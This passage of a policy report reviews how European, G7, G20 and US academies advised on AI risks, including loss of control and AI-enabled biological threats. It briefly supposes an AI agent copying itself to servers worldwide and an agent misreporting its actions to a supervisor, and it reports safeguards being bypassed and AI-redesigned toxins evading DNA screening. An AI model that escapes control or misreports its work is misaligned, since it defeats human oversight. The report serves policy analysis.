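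SAPEA is supposed to leave recommendations to the Advisors, but its working group offered several "policy options". It warned that it had not reviewed evidence on how well they would work. One option was a large public research centre for AI. Another, which matters more for severe risks, was an EU institute for "AI for social protection", partly inspired by the AI safety institutes that the UK and US were setting up. This institute would:

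- look for ways in which people could misuse AI or cause serious harm by accident;
- report regularly to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that the AI Act put in charge of general-purpose models;
- exchange information with similar institutes elsewhere;
- propose safeguards, for example limits on publishing research that could help someone make a biological weapon;
- support negotiations on binding limits on military AI.

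The proposal on publication went further than the Royal Society, which noted the trend towards "gradual" openness but did not suggest who should decide what scientists keep private.

The opinion by the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors (2024), which has the same title as SAPEA's review, does not recommend this institute. The nearest equivalent is an EU "node" to monitor AI developments and policies, including the threats and risks that AI poses in research. The Advisors also end a recommendation about guidance for researchers with one sentence calling for tools to assess, monitor and report potential misuse, such as the development of biological weapons.

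The Advisors may have kept to the question they were asked. They wrote that their recommendations specifically addressed the use of AI in research, and an institute for threats to the whole of society would have gone well beyond that. They were also not specialists in AI safety. The three who prepared the opinion were professors of nanomaterials, biorobotics and the history of Christianity, although they consulted other experts and all seven Advisors endorsed the opinion.

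The Advisors' main recommendation was a publicly funded European Distributed Institute for AI in Science (EDIRAS), which would give researchers in all subjects access to computing power, data and tools. They also wanted a European AI in science council to distribute funding, according to Research Professional News.

EDIRAS would probably have made it easier for universities to build their own models. It would have done less to help them check commercial ones, because more computing power does not give researchers access to a company's code or training data. SAPEA also cautioned that ambitious European science projects had met with mixed success, and suggested that the Commission find out why before starting another.

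### What the Commission did with the advice

The EU had no dedicated policy on the use of AI in science when the Advisors wrote their opinion, which they hoped would guide one. In 2025 the Commission published *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science*, and the Council of the EU, which represents member countries' governments, adopted conclusions on the same subject.

The Commission did roughly what the Advisors had asked for within about 20 months. It is hard to tell how much their advice influenced this, because the Commission had already shown an interest in such a policy by requesting the advice, and many European politicians were worried about falling behind the US and China. The advice probably helped to shape a strategy that the Commission was inclined to write anyway.

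### AI in emergencies

The Commission's next request about AI came from its Emergency Response Coordination Centre, which helps organise aid after disasters. The centre asked how AI could help people prepare for and respond to crises, and what the risks were. SAPEA published *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management*, a rapid review by eight experts, on 11 December 2025.

Academia Europaea's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* says that AI works best on standard tasks with plenty of data, which are typical of frequent disasters such as floods. For example, a program can compare satellite pictures taken before and after a flood and mark the damaged bridges. ALLEA's *Academies Encourage the European Commission to Adopt a Careful and Ethical Approach* emphasises that AI is less reliable in situations that are new or morally difficult. If two villages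 need the only available helicopter, for example, a person should decide where it goes.

PreventionWeb's *Artificial intelligence in emergency and crisis management* notes that the experts recommended a formal technical assessment of the risks of AI tools for crisis management. They deliberately did not list particular tools. Tina Comes, one of the experts, told the UCP Knowledge Network, an EU website for civil protection workers, that such a list would quickly have become outdated. The review instead describes what buyers should look for when they choose or test a tool. More academy reports on AI could use this approach, because good questions to ask about a model remain useful after the model has been replaced.

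The Advisors responded with a six-page statement, *Framing the risks and opportunities of AI uses in crisis management* (Ellemers, Izdebski and colleagues, 2025). They stressed that the availability of AI tools must not replace inclusive decision-making. Of the seven authors, only Naomi Ellemers had been an Advisor when the group endorsed the 2024 opinion.

The 2025 advice covers the use of AI in a disaster, but not disasters that AI might cause. The emergency centre could reasonably have asked about both, since it would have to help if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down hospitals in several countries.

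### The Leopoldina's discussion paper

The Leopoldina, Germany's national academy, which also signs the G7 academies' joint statements, published a 30-page discussion paper on generative AI in October 2024. An English translation followed. Its authors are a philosopher, a law professor and a computer scientist (Simon, Spiecker gen. Döhmann and von Luxburg 2024, *Generative AI – Beyond Euphoria and Simple Solutions*). The paper carries the academy's name and logo, but a notice at the front states that its ideas and recommendations are not the academy's position and that even the authors do not necessarily agree on everything.

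The press release for Leopoldina's *Beyond simple solutions* describes only the computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg as a member of the academy. The paper belongs to a series in which the academy lets scientists present ideas outside its formal working groups, so its authority is closer to that of an editorial than that of a working-group report.

Much of the paper is about deception. The authors distinguish four kinds:

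- People may not realise that they are talking to a machine.
- They may know it is a machine but believe that it understands them or feels empathy.
- They may believe a fake text, picture or video.
- They may not know whether a program has found existing information or made up something new.

The paper also questions the value of "explainable AI", methods that give reasons for a system's decisions. In one example, a bank's AI system rejects Mr Schmidt's loan application, and an explanation program reports that he is too old and earns too little. The program only looked for a plausible reason after the decision. Another method might give a different reason, and a dishonest bank could design the program to hide discrimination. Where people need a real explanation, the paper favours a simpler model that people can understand directly, even if its results are sometimes worse.

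The paper warns that asking a chatbot to explain itself does not solve the problem, because its explanation may sound logical and still be wrong. The warning also applies to loss of control, since a supervisor who relies on an AI agent's account of its actions may not notice that the agent has done something else.

Another concern is that companies build the same few models into many products. A mistake in one model can then affect every product that uses it, and users may not know that these products share a model. The paper calls AI a kind of critical infrastructure for this reason, but it mostly discusses biased or very similar results, not the failure of essential services.

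### "Pseudo debates" about the end of humanity

Simon and her co-authors want people to concentrate on "real and urgent risks" and not be distracted by "pseudo debates" such as those about the end of humanity due to AI, conscious chatbots and the dissolution of the labour market. Other academies had taken some of these subjects more seriously. The Australian academies listed mass unemployment among the possible global risks of AI in 2019, and the UK academies called for systems to reduce concerns about existential risk in 2023.

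The main reason given is that AI systems currently have no understanding or consciousness and only recombine patterns from their training data. This is a fair objection to the claim that chatbots are conscious, but a much weaker one to worries about loss of control. If an AI agent copies itself to servers around the world, its operators will have the same trouble finding the copies whether or not it understands what it is doing. The argument also covers only current systems, while people who worry about human extinction are mostly thinking of future ones.

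The paper discusses weak human control. It describes the loss of control as most severe when people cannot change a decision made by AI, and states that complex autonomous systems may depend on people being unable to do so. It treats this mainly as a question of legal and political responsibility. For example, if an autonomous system wrongly cuts off a family's benefits, the family needs to know whom to sue. The paper does not discuss what would happen if nobody could stop the system.

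The paper dismisses the most extreme warnings about AI, but it also describes many risks as poorly covered by the AI Act and other laws, and calls for urgent regulation.

The Leopoldina's other work on AI in 2024 seems to have covered different subjects. The contents page of its annual report, *Jahresbericht 2024* (2025), lists three AI activities: the discussion paper, a research summit focused on AI, and work on what neuroscience can contribute to AI.

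### Why other experts drafted the rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, and the AI Office organised the writing of a code of practice to explain how companies could comply. Independent experts led the drafting, and companies, academics and civil society groups commented. The work did not go through the Scientific Advice Mechanism.

The first is that the Commission asked the academies about something else. In July 2023 Vestager was responsible for digital policy and was also standing in as research commissioner, so she could have asked about the risks of frontier AI. But negotiations on the AI Act were already well advanced, and an evidence review arriving in April 2024 would have been too late to affect the political agreement of December 2023.

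Drafting a code also differs from SAPEA's work, which is to summarise published evidence and then disband the working group. Drafters have to agree on detailed procedures, such as how a company should test a model before release, and revise them after hearing from the companies. Academies could have nominated good people for the drafting, but the usual sequence of review and opinion would have been an awkward way to do it.

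Academics were at a further disadvantage because many of the people who knew most about frontier models worked for the companies that built them. SAPEA's own figures on spending and recruitment show the extent of this. They are a good reason to include independent scientists in the drafting, but also help explain why the Commission could not rely on academies alone.

This division of labour was mostly sensible, but it made nobody responsible for deciding whether a research model was too dangerous to publish. If a university team trained a model to design viruses for gene therapy and used it only for research, the exemption in the AI Act would probably apply. Under the Advisors' recommendations, the team would get only guidance and a way to report misuse. The institute that SAPEA suggested could at least have proposed rules for such cases.

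## 2019–2026: the joint statements of the G7 academies

Unlike the advice to the European Commission, the joint statements of the G7 science academies are signed by the academies themselves. Two of them, from 2019 and 2024, are titled "Artificial intelligence and society", and the academies addressed AI again in a 2025 statement on advanced technologies and data security.

### How the academies agree on a text

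The G7 academies have met almost every year since 2005. The Royal Society of Canada (2026) called 2026 the 22nd consecutive year, but the InterAcademy Partnership found no statements for 2014, when the other members suspended Russia from what was then the G8.

The host country's academy leads the process and strongly influences the choice of subjects. In 2019, for example, the French Académie des sciences proposed all three themes, according to the Leopoldina's *G7 Statements 2019* (2019). How the subjects relate to the summit agenda is less clear. The Leopoldina's *G7 Policy Advice* describes the statements as dealing with topics on the agenda, but its *Brain Health, the Arctic and Satellites* (2026) describes that year's topics as ones the academies were proposing for the agenda. The difference matters for AI because academies that wait for the agenda cannot warn leaders about a risk the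 leaders have not yet noticed.

Expert groups from the academies draft the statements over several months, then each academy reviews and approves them. The academies present the final texts to the host government. Officials known as Sherpas, who prepare the summit for each leader, pass them on to the other governments. In 2025 the academies submitted their statements on 8 May for a summit that began on 15 June, according to the Royal Society of Canada (2025). In 2026 they submitted them less than four weeks before the summit. This leaves little time to add a new idea to a summit declaration, so the academies may have more influence through their contacts with officials while still drafting the statements.

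The signatories can vary. The British Academy signed the 2024 text on AI alongside the seven science academies. In 2025 the Royal Society of Canada listed three statements, but the Royal Society's *G7 science academies release 2025 statements on advancing science for society* (2025) mentions only two, both of which the Royal Society signed, and omits the one on migration. The Royal Society gave no reason for the omission, but it may not have signed that statement.

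### 2019: AI as a set of specialised tools

The Académie des sciences published the first statement, the G7 science academies' *Artificial intelligence and society*, on 6 May 2019, more than three months before the summit in Biarritz. It is five pages long and has eight recommendations. The risks it covers include job losses, wider inequality, loss of privacy, bias, decisions that nobody can explain, and autonomous weapons.

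Most of the advice resembles that of the Royal Society's 2017 report. The academies wanted better data, research on explainable AI, education for the public, and staff exchanges between companies and public research. They also wanted people to be able to challenge important decisions that AI suggests, for example by refusing a treatment.

The firmest safety recommendation was that AI systems and data should be safe and secure, which "may require provably correct systems" where people are vulnerable. A program is provably correct if engineers can show mathematically that it always does what its specification requires. For example, they might prove that the program controlling a train's doors never opens them while the train is moving. This is much harder for a program that has learned to recognise pedestrians from photographs, because nobody can write an exact definition of a pedestrian to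 check it against.

The academies came closest to addressing loss of control when they discussed systems that keep learning after release. They warned that such a system can drift from its original behaviour, for example by becoming biased against women, and recommended that people monitor its output. They assumed that someone who noticed the drift would be able to stop it.

War was the only large-scale violence the academies considered. They wrote that autonomous weapons might start an arms race, make war more likely, or help oppressors and terrorists. They noted that some organisations wanted a ban, but took no position on one themselves. They recommended only that "the relevant UN body" consider international commitments to limit the risks.

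Near the end, the academies cautioned that expectations "often over estimate the pace of technological change" and that fantasy stories influence the popular view of AI. The first remark comes from a passage on robots, where it has proved fairly accurate, but it would have been poor guidance on software, since ChatGPT appeared three and a half years later.

### 2024: guarantees before deployment

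Over the next four years, no S7 statement was specifically about AI. In 2023, the first summit year after the release of ChatGPT, the academies wrote about the ocean, climate risks and the health of older people. The G7 leaders moved faster on AI, and in October 2023 they published guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI.

The G7 science academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2024) refers to both documents and contains 12 recommendations in about three pages. Italy's Accademia Nazionale dei Lincei oversaw the work, according to the farming news outlet Feedstuffs (*G7 Science Academies call for action on AI, antibiotics, ag production*).

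The first recommendation is about "powerful AI systems", which could endanger the public if people misuse them. The academies wanted organisations to secure these systems against cyber and physical attacks. This would help prevent the theft of a company's model, but it would not stop a customer from using the model to help with a cyberattack. The rest of the recommendation is about protecting personal data.

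The second is much stronger. The academies wrote that as AI systems become more capable and "present greater risks to human control", "formal safety guarantees will be required before deployment can proceed". They did not use the term "loss of control", but the sentence is clearly about that.

It is unclear how much the academies were asking for. A formal guarantee usually means a mathematical proof, and nobody can yet prove that a large language model will behave safely. If the academies meant a proof, they were calling on companies not to release the most capable models until one exists. But they then recommended strict testing standards and monitoring after release, ideally by independent bodies, so they may have meant only that the tests should be very thorough. The words "will be required" could also be either a demand or a prediction. The academies did not specify how capable a system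 must be for the requirement to apply, or who would enforce it.

The tenth recommendation, which partly answers the last question, is that society should use regulators and democratic processes to draw "red lines", and that developers should have to demonstrate that their systems do not cross them. Similarly, drug companies have to show that a medicine is safe before they can sell it. The academies did not propose any red lines.

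They also wanted democratic oversight of decisions to release powerful open-source models, which anyone can download. They wanted "all instances" of an open-source system to meet the same safety rules as a company's private one. The principle is reasonable, but a regulator would struggle to apply it. If 10,000 people download a model and one removes its safeguards, the regulator will probably never find out.

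The table compares the wording of the two statements.

| Subject | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of safety | "May" be needed where people are vulnerable | "Will be required" as risks to human control grow |
| Misuse | Mainly in connection with weapons | First recommendation, on securing powerful systems |
| Autonomous weapons | A UN body should consider limits | "Quick action" is key, but no choice between a ban and strict regulation |
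| Open-source models | No recommendation | Same safety rules as for private systems |
| Who must show that a system is acceptable? | Not specified | The developer |
| Jobs | Study the effects and share the benefits | Consider incentives for AI that meets unmet needs instead of replacing workers |

The other 2024 recommendations cover copyright, access to computing power, energy use, AI-generated content and education. In the eighth, the academies called for AI to match human values and added that dealing with near-term risks is critical to maintaining trust and encouraging people to adopt useful technology. The UK academies had given much the same reason after the Bletchley summit.

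The academies also issued a statement on nuclear arms control in 2024, so they were willing to write about potential catastrophes. But their AI statement did not explain how a system might escape human control or what damage it could do, so it gave readers who doubted the danger no reason to change their minds.

Individual academies' positions are sometimes hard to reconcile with the joint statement. The Leopoldina's president signed it a few months before the Leopoldina published the discussion paper that dismissed talk of AI ending humanity as a "pseudo debate". The two do not strictly contradict each other, because the paper was not the academy's position and a loss of control over AI would not necessarily kill everyone. But a German official who read both would have little idea how worried the academy was.

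### 2025: AI as part of data security

The Royal Society of Canada led the work on the G7 science academies' *Advanced Technologies and Data Security*, a four-page statement dated 8 May 2025. The Leopoldina's catalogue lists it under generative AI, large language models, privacy, innovation policy and big data.

The academies sensibly cited the first *International AI Safety Report*, which had just reviewed the evidence. They had not produced such a review together, so they depended on outsiders for one.

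Bettina Rockenbach, the Leopoldina's president, was responsible for the subject at the Ottawa meeting. She told the Leopoldina (2025) press office that her panel had discussed how to manage and regulate AI applications and handle data responsibly. Mark Walport of the Royal Society said that research was fundamental to understanding and managing AI's potential risks. He wanted the G7 to address ethics, fair access and the technology's future directions. Neither leader repeated the call for formal guarantees before deployment.

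### 2026: no statement on AI for Évian

The G7 academies' three statements for the 2026 summit in Évian concern the Arctic, large satellite constellations and brain health, according to the Royal Society's *G7 science academies release 2026 statements on addressing global challenges* (2026). None is about the risks of AI. In the Leopoldina's summaries, AI appears only as a tool for brain research, along with large datasets, imaging and genomics.

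The leaders still devoted a session to AI on the last day, 17 June, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic attended, according to the Associated Press' *G7 summit focuses on contentious future of AI and US dominance* (2026). Macron, the host, called regulation imperative. The Financial Express' *Inside G7 Summit's AI talks* quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman telling the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." This was good advice, but it came from the head of a lab, and the academies had not offered an independent view that year.

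The academies chose only three subjects, and may have left out AI because they had written about it in each of the previous two years and leaders could already read the second *International AI Safety Report*. However, they asked the G7 to create an advisory council on brain health to identify new developments and ensure ethical oversight. They had not proposed an equivalent council for AI in 2019 or 2024.

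### Do leaders follow the academies?

Ben Bleasdale, a consultant, carried out the InterAcademy Partnership's comparison, which covered 46 academy texts and 76 leaders' texts from the G7, G8 and G20 meetings of 2013 to 2023. He sorted their contents by hand into 42 themes and recorded, for each year, whether the academies and the leaders had treated each theme as major, treated it as minor or left it out.

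He found four patterns:

- On climate change and many other themes, both groups were active at the same time.
- On neglected tropical diseases, the academies came first and the leaders took up the subject.
- On neuroscience, the academies wrote repeatedly and the leaders showed little interest.
- On economic growth, intellectual property and AI, the leaders came first or paid more attention.

AI was the only emerging technology in the study to get substantial attention from leaders, who ignored robotics and almost ignored quantum technology. G7 leaders adopted a "common vision" for the future of AI at their 2018 summit in Charlevoix, Canada, a year before the academies' first full statement on AI.

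The study has several limits. Bleasdale interviewed nobody, so he could not find out whether officials had read or used the statements, and he claims only correlation. The study compares themes, not recommendations, so if the academies ask for proofs of safety and the leaders praise AI for creating jobs, both count as mentions of AI. It also combines the G7 and G20 texts for each year, which hides the order of events within a year. It ends in 2023, before the academies made their strongest recommendation on human control.

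The InterAcademy Partnership is a network of academies, so it has an interest in showing that academies matter. Its conclusion that the system is largely working is therefore less persuasive than its finding on AI, which is unflattering to its members. It suggested that on such subjects academies should follow leaders' declarations more closely and contribute before scientists reach a consensus, as long as they openly acknowledge the lack of one. That approach would suit loss of control well, where the main difficulty is that experts disagree about how likely it is.

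### The G20 academies

The G20 academies began issuing similar advice in 2017, but none of their statements up to 2023 was mainly about AI. According to the Brazilian Academy of Sciences' *ABC leads Science 20 2024* (2024), the academy suggested AI as one of five themes for the 2024 summit, and academies from most G20 countries started work in Rio de Janeiro in March. They presented a joint statement to the Brazilian government on 30 July (Leopoldina, 2024).

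A separate paper from the meeting's AI task force, *Artificial Intelligence: Ethics, Social Impact, Regulation, and Knowledge Sharing* (2024), goes further than the G7 text in one respect, by calling it essential to solve the problem of "constraining and aligning" systems that may become more capable than people in many ways. It also urges G20 countries to discuss new intergovernmental institutions to oversee AI that could operate beyond human control. But it warns against overregulation and has much more on development, education and inequality than on control.

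However, the paper is a chair's summary, and a note at the top says that not all the academies necessarily share its positions, so it would be wrong to quote it as the view of the world's leading academies. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Science20 (S20) 2025 Statement* (2025) shows that the next year's subject was climate change and well-being. According to the G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto, the leaders' declaration in November 2025 made few references to the role of science in shaping policy on AI or other priorities.

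### What the signatures are worth

National academies in seven countries back the 2024 sentence on human control, including the academy of the US, where many of the leading AI companies are based. Ministers cannot easily dismiss it as the opinion of one country or a few worried researchers. It is also stronger than what several of the signatories have written alone. The Royal Society, for example, excluded artificial general intelligence from its large report on AI in science that same year.

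The drawback is that every academy has to accept the text. An official who has to turn the sentence into a law needs to know which models it covers, what evidence counts as a guarantee and which agency should check it. A consensus study would normally provide at least some of this, along with references. The 2024 statement cites no studies, so the official cannot look up why the academies thought the risk to human control was growing.

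The process, as the academies describe it, includes no follow-up. Nobody has to report a year later on whether governments have required safety guarantees or developers have found a way to provide them. The academies could write such a report themselves in a page or two, but the next host may prefer a new subject. If the G7 presidency keeps to its usual rotation, the United States will host in 2027 and the National Academy of Sciences will lead the process.

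## 2023–2025: the US study of AI and biological risk

In 2024, a National Academies committee was reviewing the evidence on whether AI could help someone design a virus that starts a pandemic. In March 2025 it concluded that the tools available at the time could not. Scientists lacked the data to train a tool that could, and anyone who designs a virus on a computer still has to make it in a laboratory.

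### Who asked and who answered

According to its co-chairs' preface, the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) originated in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which directed the Defense Department to request the study. The department and the National Academy of Sciences funded the work, and the committee thanked the department for "guidance in forming the scope". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The National Academies released the report on 14 March and briefed members of Congress and their staff.

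The 12 committee members were specialists in AI, infectious agents and biosecurity, and only one of them belonged to any of the three academies. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan and Lynda Stuart of the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design co-chaired the committee. Stuart's institute develops the kind of AI tools the committee was assessing, so she knew them well but also had a professional interest in their future. Other members worked for Microsoft and for Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company. None worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, though John Jumper of Google DeepMind spoke at the first meeting. So did Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety had organised a public warning in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction.

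### Biological tools, but not chatbots

The study covered AI tools trained on biological data, such as programs that predict the shape of a protein. It also covered language models trained or adapted for biology. The National Academies excluded general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, except as a possible future way to operate the specialised tools.

This left out a large part of the problem. A specialised tool might help an expert make something worse than nature has produced, but a chatbot might help people with little training, who are far more numerous, attempt an attack at all. The National Academies acknowledged that most earlier risk assessments had been about chatbots, and that there was a "distinct lack of empirical data" on the biological tools the committee was studying.

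The study also used no classified information and did not assess who might want to carry out an attack. For a full threat assessment, it referred readers to a framework from a 2018 National Academies report. The framework has four factors: how easy a technology is to use, how well the result would work as a weapon, what skills and resources an attacker would need, and how well society could limit the harm.

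### Designing something and making it

The committee based its analysis on a cycle biologists call design, build, test and learn. Suppose Dr Moreau wants an enzyme that removes grease in cold water. An AI tool can suggest thousands of candidates in a few days. She then has to order the DNA for the most promising ones, get bacteria to produce the enzymes, and try them on greasy cloth. Most will probably fail. She gives the results to the tool, which makes better suggestions, and the cycle starts again.

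The National Academies found that AI helped most with ideas and design, but did not necessarily make the laboratory work easier. Biology differs in this way from deepfakes, which can do harm as soon as a computer produces them.

Automated laboratories could eventually change this. The National Academies noted that existing ones are expensive, usually do one kind of work, and still need a lot of human help. The committee treated laboratories that run the whole cycle by themselves as a future capability that malicious people might exploit.

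The committee went too far when it wrote that the capabilities of biological AI models do not affect the bottleneck in physical production. It also wrote that good models can reduce the number of designs scientists need to test. If Dr Moreau has to make 50 enzymes instead of 5,000, she still has to do laboratory work, but AI has made it much easier.

### Why data were a limit

The National Academies explained that a model has to learn how a virus behaves from data, because nobody knows most of the rules that determine it. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from about 200,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. AlphaGo, by contrast, could practise against itself because programmers know the rules of Go.

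Nothing similar exists for the dangerous properties of viruses. Scientists have shared more than 15 million genetic sequences of the virus that causes COVID-19, but they have measured properties such as how well the virus avoids the immune system for only a small fraction of them. A model can learn from the sequences what the virus looks like, but it learns much less about what each genetic change does.

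The committee also gave the example of harmless viruses that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. Researchers have comparatively good data on these viruses but still need several rounds of laboratory work to redirect one to a different kind of cell. How severe a disease is and how easily it spreads depend on many genes, the person infected and evolution. The committee thought some of this might remain unpredictable even with the best AI.

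### What the tools could do

| Task | The committee's conclusion |
|---|---|
| Design or redesign a simple molecule, such as a toxin | Tools could already do this, but any harm would probably be local |
| Make an existing pathogen more dangerous | Tools might predict a few specific features, but poor data and biological complexity limited them |
| Design a new virus | No tool could do this, and no known dataset could train one |

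Of these three, the committee considered the design of a new virus the greatest potential danger. Overall, it concluded that AI tools could not yet be used to design and build an infectious agent "with epidemic or pandemic potential". One member wrote in the newsletter The Connected Ideas Project that the truth was "neither so dire nor so utopian" as people often claimed.

The committee used the word "currently" often in the report and listed developments that would change its conclusions, including models that accurately predict how easily a disease spreads, designs that need almost no testing, and better automated laboratories.

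### Monitoring, data and safeguards

Only one of the committee's seven recommendations was about watching for dangerous capabilities. Three were about detecting and treating disease, including a partnership to provide AI tools and computing power in an emergency, and three were about data. The press release, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025), gives a similar impression of the priorities.

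The committee proposed an "if-then" strategy for monitoring. For example, if researchers collect data that clearly link viral genes to disease severity, the government should test whether AI models can now predict or design that severity. The Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute would run the system. This approach suits a fast-moving technology because nobody has to forecast when a capability will arrive, and a new dataset can give early warning. But the committee did not set the thresholds itself, and in most of its examples, crossing one would lead only to further assessment.

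The committee rejected withholding large amounts of biological data from AI models. It argued that nobody can identify in advance which data points make a model dangerous, and that the same data help to develop vaccines. It wanted the government to pay for more high-quality public data and keep records of where they came from. This conflicts somewhat with its main conclusion, because if a lack of data is one of the two things preventing a catastrophe, collecting more will weaken that protection. The committee suggested only that a risk-benefit assessment "may be useful".

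The main physical safeguard is DNA screening. Companies that make DNA to order check whether a sequence matches a known danger and whether the customer is legitimate. The National Academies called screening a critical but imperfect checkpoint. AI can redesign a toxin so that its sequence no longer resembles known ones, and future desktop machines may let people make DNA without ordering it. The committee wanted more research on screening, including ways to use AI for it.

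The study was cautious about restricting the AI tools themselves. Researchers designing an mpox vaccine had lost several weeks because the developers of AlphaFold 3 had blocked work on certain viruses. The delay was a real drawback, but the researchers eventually got access, so the case is also an example of a safeguard that let legitimate users through.

### AI-designed viruses, six months later

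In September 2025 King, Driscoll and colleagues published a preprint, *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*. They used AI models to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 of these genomes in the laboratory, and 16 worked. Brian Hie, one of the senior researchers, had been the committee's consultant and had surveyed the field for it in a background paper, *Mapping the Landscape of AI-Enabled Biological Design* (Hie, 2025).

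The preprint does not contradict the committee's overall conclusion. Bacteriophages of this kind do not infect people and have tiny genomes. The researchers started from a virus that scientists have studied for decades, and they still had to build and test every design, about 95% of which failed. The work does not show that AI can predict how a human disease will spread.

The work by King and colleagues does undermine some of the committee's broader statements. The committee had written that designing viruses able to reproduce, by building them up with protein design models, was "far beyond the capabilities of existing tools". Within months, King and colleagues produced working viruses using a different method, a model of whole genomes. They needed only sequences, without detailed measurements of what most of them do, and laboratory tests to discard the failures, though they did not produce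 a virus with properties chosen in advance.

Under the committee's strategy, a model that can "predictably generate" a new virus able to reproduce should prompt an assessment of the risk of biological weapons. Whether 16 successes in about 300 attempts is predictable is debatable, but it is close enough that the government should have made that assessment.

The models in the preprint were useful for designing bacteriophages even though their developers had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data. Excluding a large category of data may therefore be more practical than the committee thought. It is not a complete safeguard, since someone with the missing data could train a model further.

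### Screening after the report

Later research supported the committee's warning about toxins. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), from a US group that campaigns for stronger defences, describes research from late 2025 in which AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins got past most commercial screening programs. The commission overstates the evidence when it says the proteins kept their function, because the researchers predicted this on a computer and did not make the toxins. They also worked with screening companies to improve the software.

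The commission noted in July 2026 that no federal framework required AI developers to evaluate biological risk before releasing a model. An "if-then" strategy would be hard to run without such a requirement, because the government would depend on companies to voluntarily disclose what their models can do.

### A trial with novices

The best evidence on whether AI helps people do laboratory work comes from a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). In the summer of 2025 they assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet either with or without language models. The participants attempted tasks that together resembled the process of producing a virus.

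About four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with about five without it (6.6%), a difference too small to be meaningful. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, though even this gap could be due to chance. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

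The result supports the committee's view that laboratory work is a serious barrier, although the committee had not studied chatbots. It does not rule out that AI helps, because the upper end of the range would be a large effect. The trial also could not test how much AI helps a trained biologist, and it used models from mid-2025. Much more capable models have appeared since.

### Plans, experts and developers' thresholds

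Evidence about planning is less reassuring. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense reports that, in controlled trials, people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they could use a frontier model. The trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that a plan is much easier to write than to carry out, but better plans may matter more to a group that already has a laboratory.

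The committee briefly discussed language models, though they were outside its scope. It wrote that they "cannot reason well" but were improving and might one day become real partners in research. The claim about reasoning was already becoming outdated when the report came out. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards for a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic training make biological weapons, and OpenAI took similar precautions in July.

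In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's assessment of its own product agrees with the committee about new weapons but not about how much AI could help in general.

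There is little public evidence of actual attempts. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* describes a September 2026 report by Anthropic on working scientists who had got around its biological safeguards. Anthropic did not claim that they meant harm.

### Which reasons have lasted

The need to make and test a design is the barrier that has weakened least. The Congressional Research Service still cites it as a reason for caution about what AI designs can do, and the laboratory results from 2025 support it. The lack of data on what makes a virus severe or contagious in people also still appears to be a barrier. The NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, described progress in biological AI tools in spring 2026 as steady and incremental. It added that AI coding agents were making computational biology easier, which weakens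 a third barrier, the need for expertise.

The committee's claims that no tool could design a virus and that language models reason badly were out of date within a year. Its decision to exclude general chatbots is now the most outdated, because an AI agent can search the literature, operate the specialised tools and explain the results to someone who could not have used them alone. The committee foresaw this combination, but its conclusions cover only the specialised tools on their own.

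## 2023–2025: the US study of machine learning in safety-critical systems

A National Academies committee studied machine learning in safety-critical systems such as driverless cars, surgical robots and power grids. Its report, *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications*, came out on 22 October 2025. The committee concluded that machine learning falls well short of the standards engineers apply to such systems. It did not study chatbots or most of what people call "AI safety".

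### Who paid and who took part

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds research on catastrophic risks from AI, paid for the study. The National Academies name no other sponsor. The federal law on advisory committees does not cover studies funded solely by a foundation, so it would not have applied.

George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania chaired the committee. Nine of its 11 members came from universities, one from IBM and one from Microsoft. One of the academics resigned in July 2024. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, which builds frontier models, was among the people who briefed the committee.

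In the statement of task, the National Academies asked how engineers can make machine learning trustworthy in safety-critical applications, "especially very large or complex models". They let the committee give findings and conclusions but no recommendations, which is unusual for a consensus study. Gaulin nevertheless reported in the trade magazine Lab Manager that the National Academies were calling for stronger safeguards, which is understandable because the committee often wrote that something "is needed". But the committee did not direct its findings at particular agencies, so no agency has to respond.

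### How safety engineers work

Safety engineers define risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is. They call a system safe when its risk is below the **tolerable risk**, the level society accepts for that use. This level can change over time, and the National Academies note that the Wright brothers accepted far more danger than people accept in aviation today.

Suppose a company wants to run a driverless bus between a hospital's buildings. Its engineers would:

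1. list the hazards, for example that the bus might hit a patient crossing the road;
2. estimate how likely and how severe each one is;
3. choose safeguards and set requirements, for example that the bus must detect a person 40 metres away;
4. build the bus, and have a separate team test the parts and the whole vehicle against the requirements;
5. write a **safety case**, an argument backed by evidence that the remaining risk is tolerable;
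6. monitor the bus in service and test it again after any change.

Engineers also rate systems by how much depends on them. Traffic lights might need only the lowest of four safety integrity levels, whereas an airliner's electronic flight controls need the highest, which requires more backup systems and stricter testing. The approach has worked very well in aviation. At the 2022 accident rate, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before being in a fatal accident.

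### Why accuracy is not enough

Machine learning starts with data instead of hazards. Engineers train a model to make as few errors as possible on average, and the training examples take the place of a written specification.

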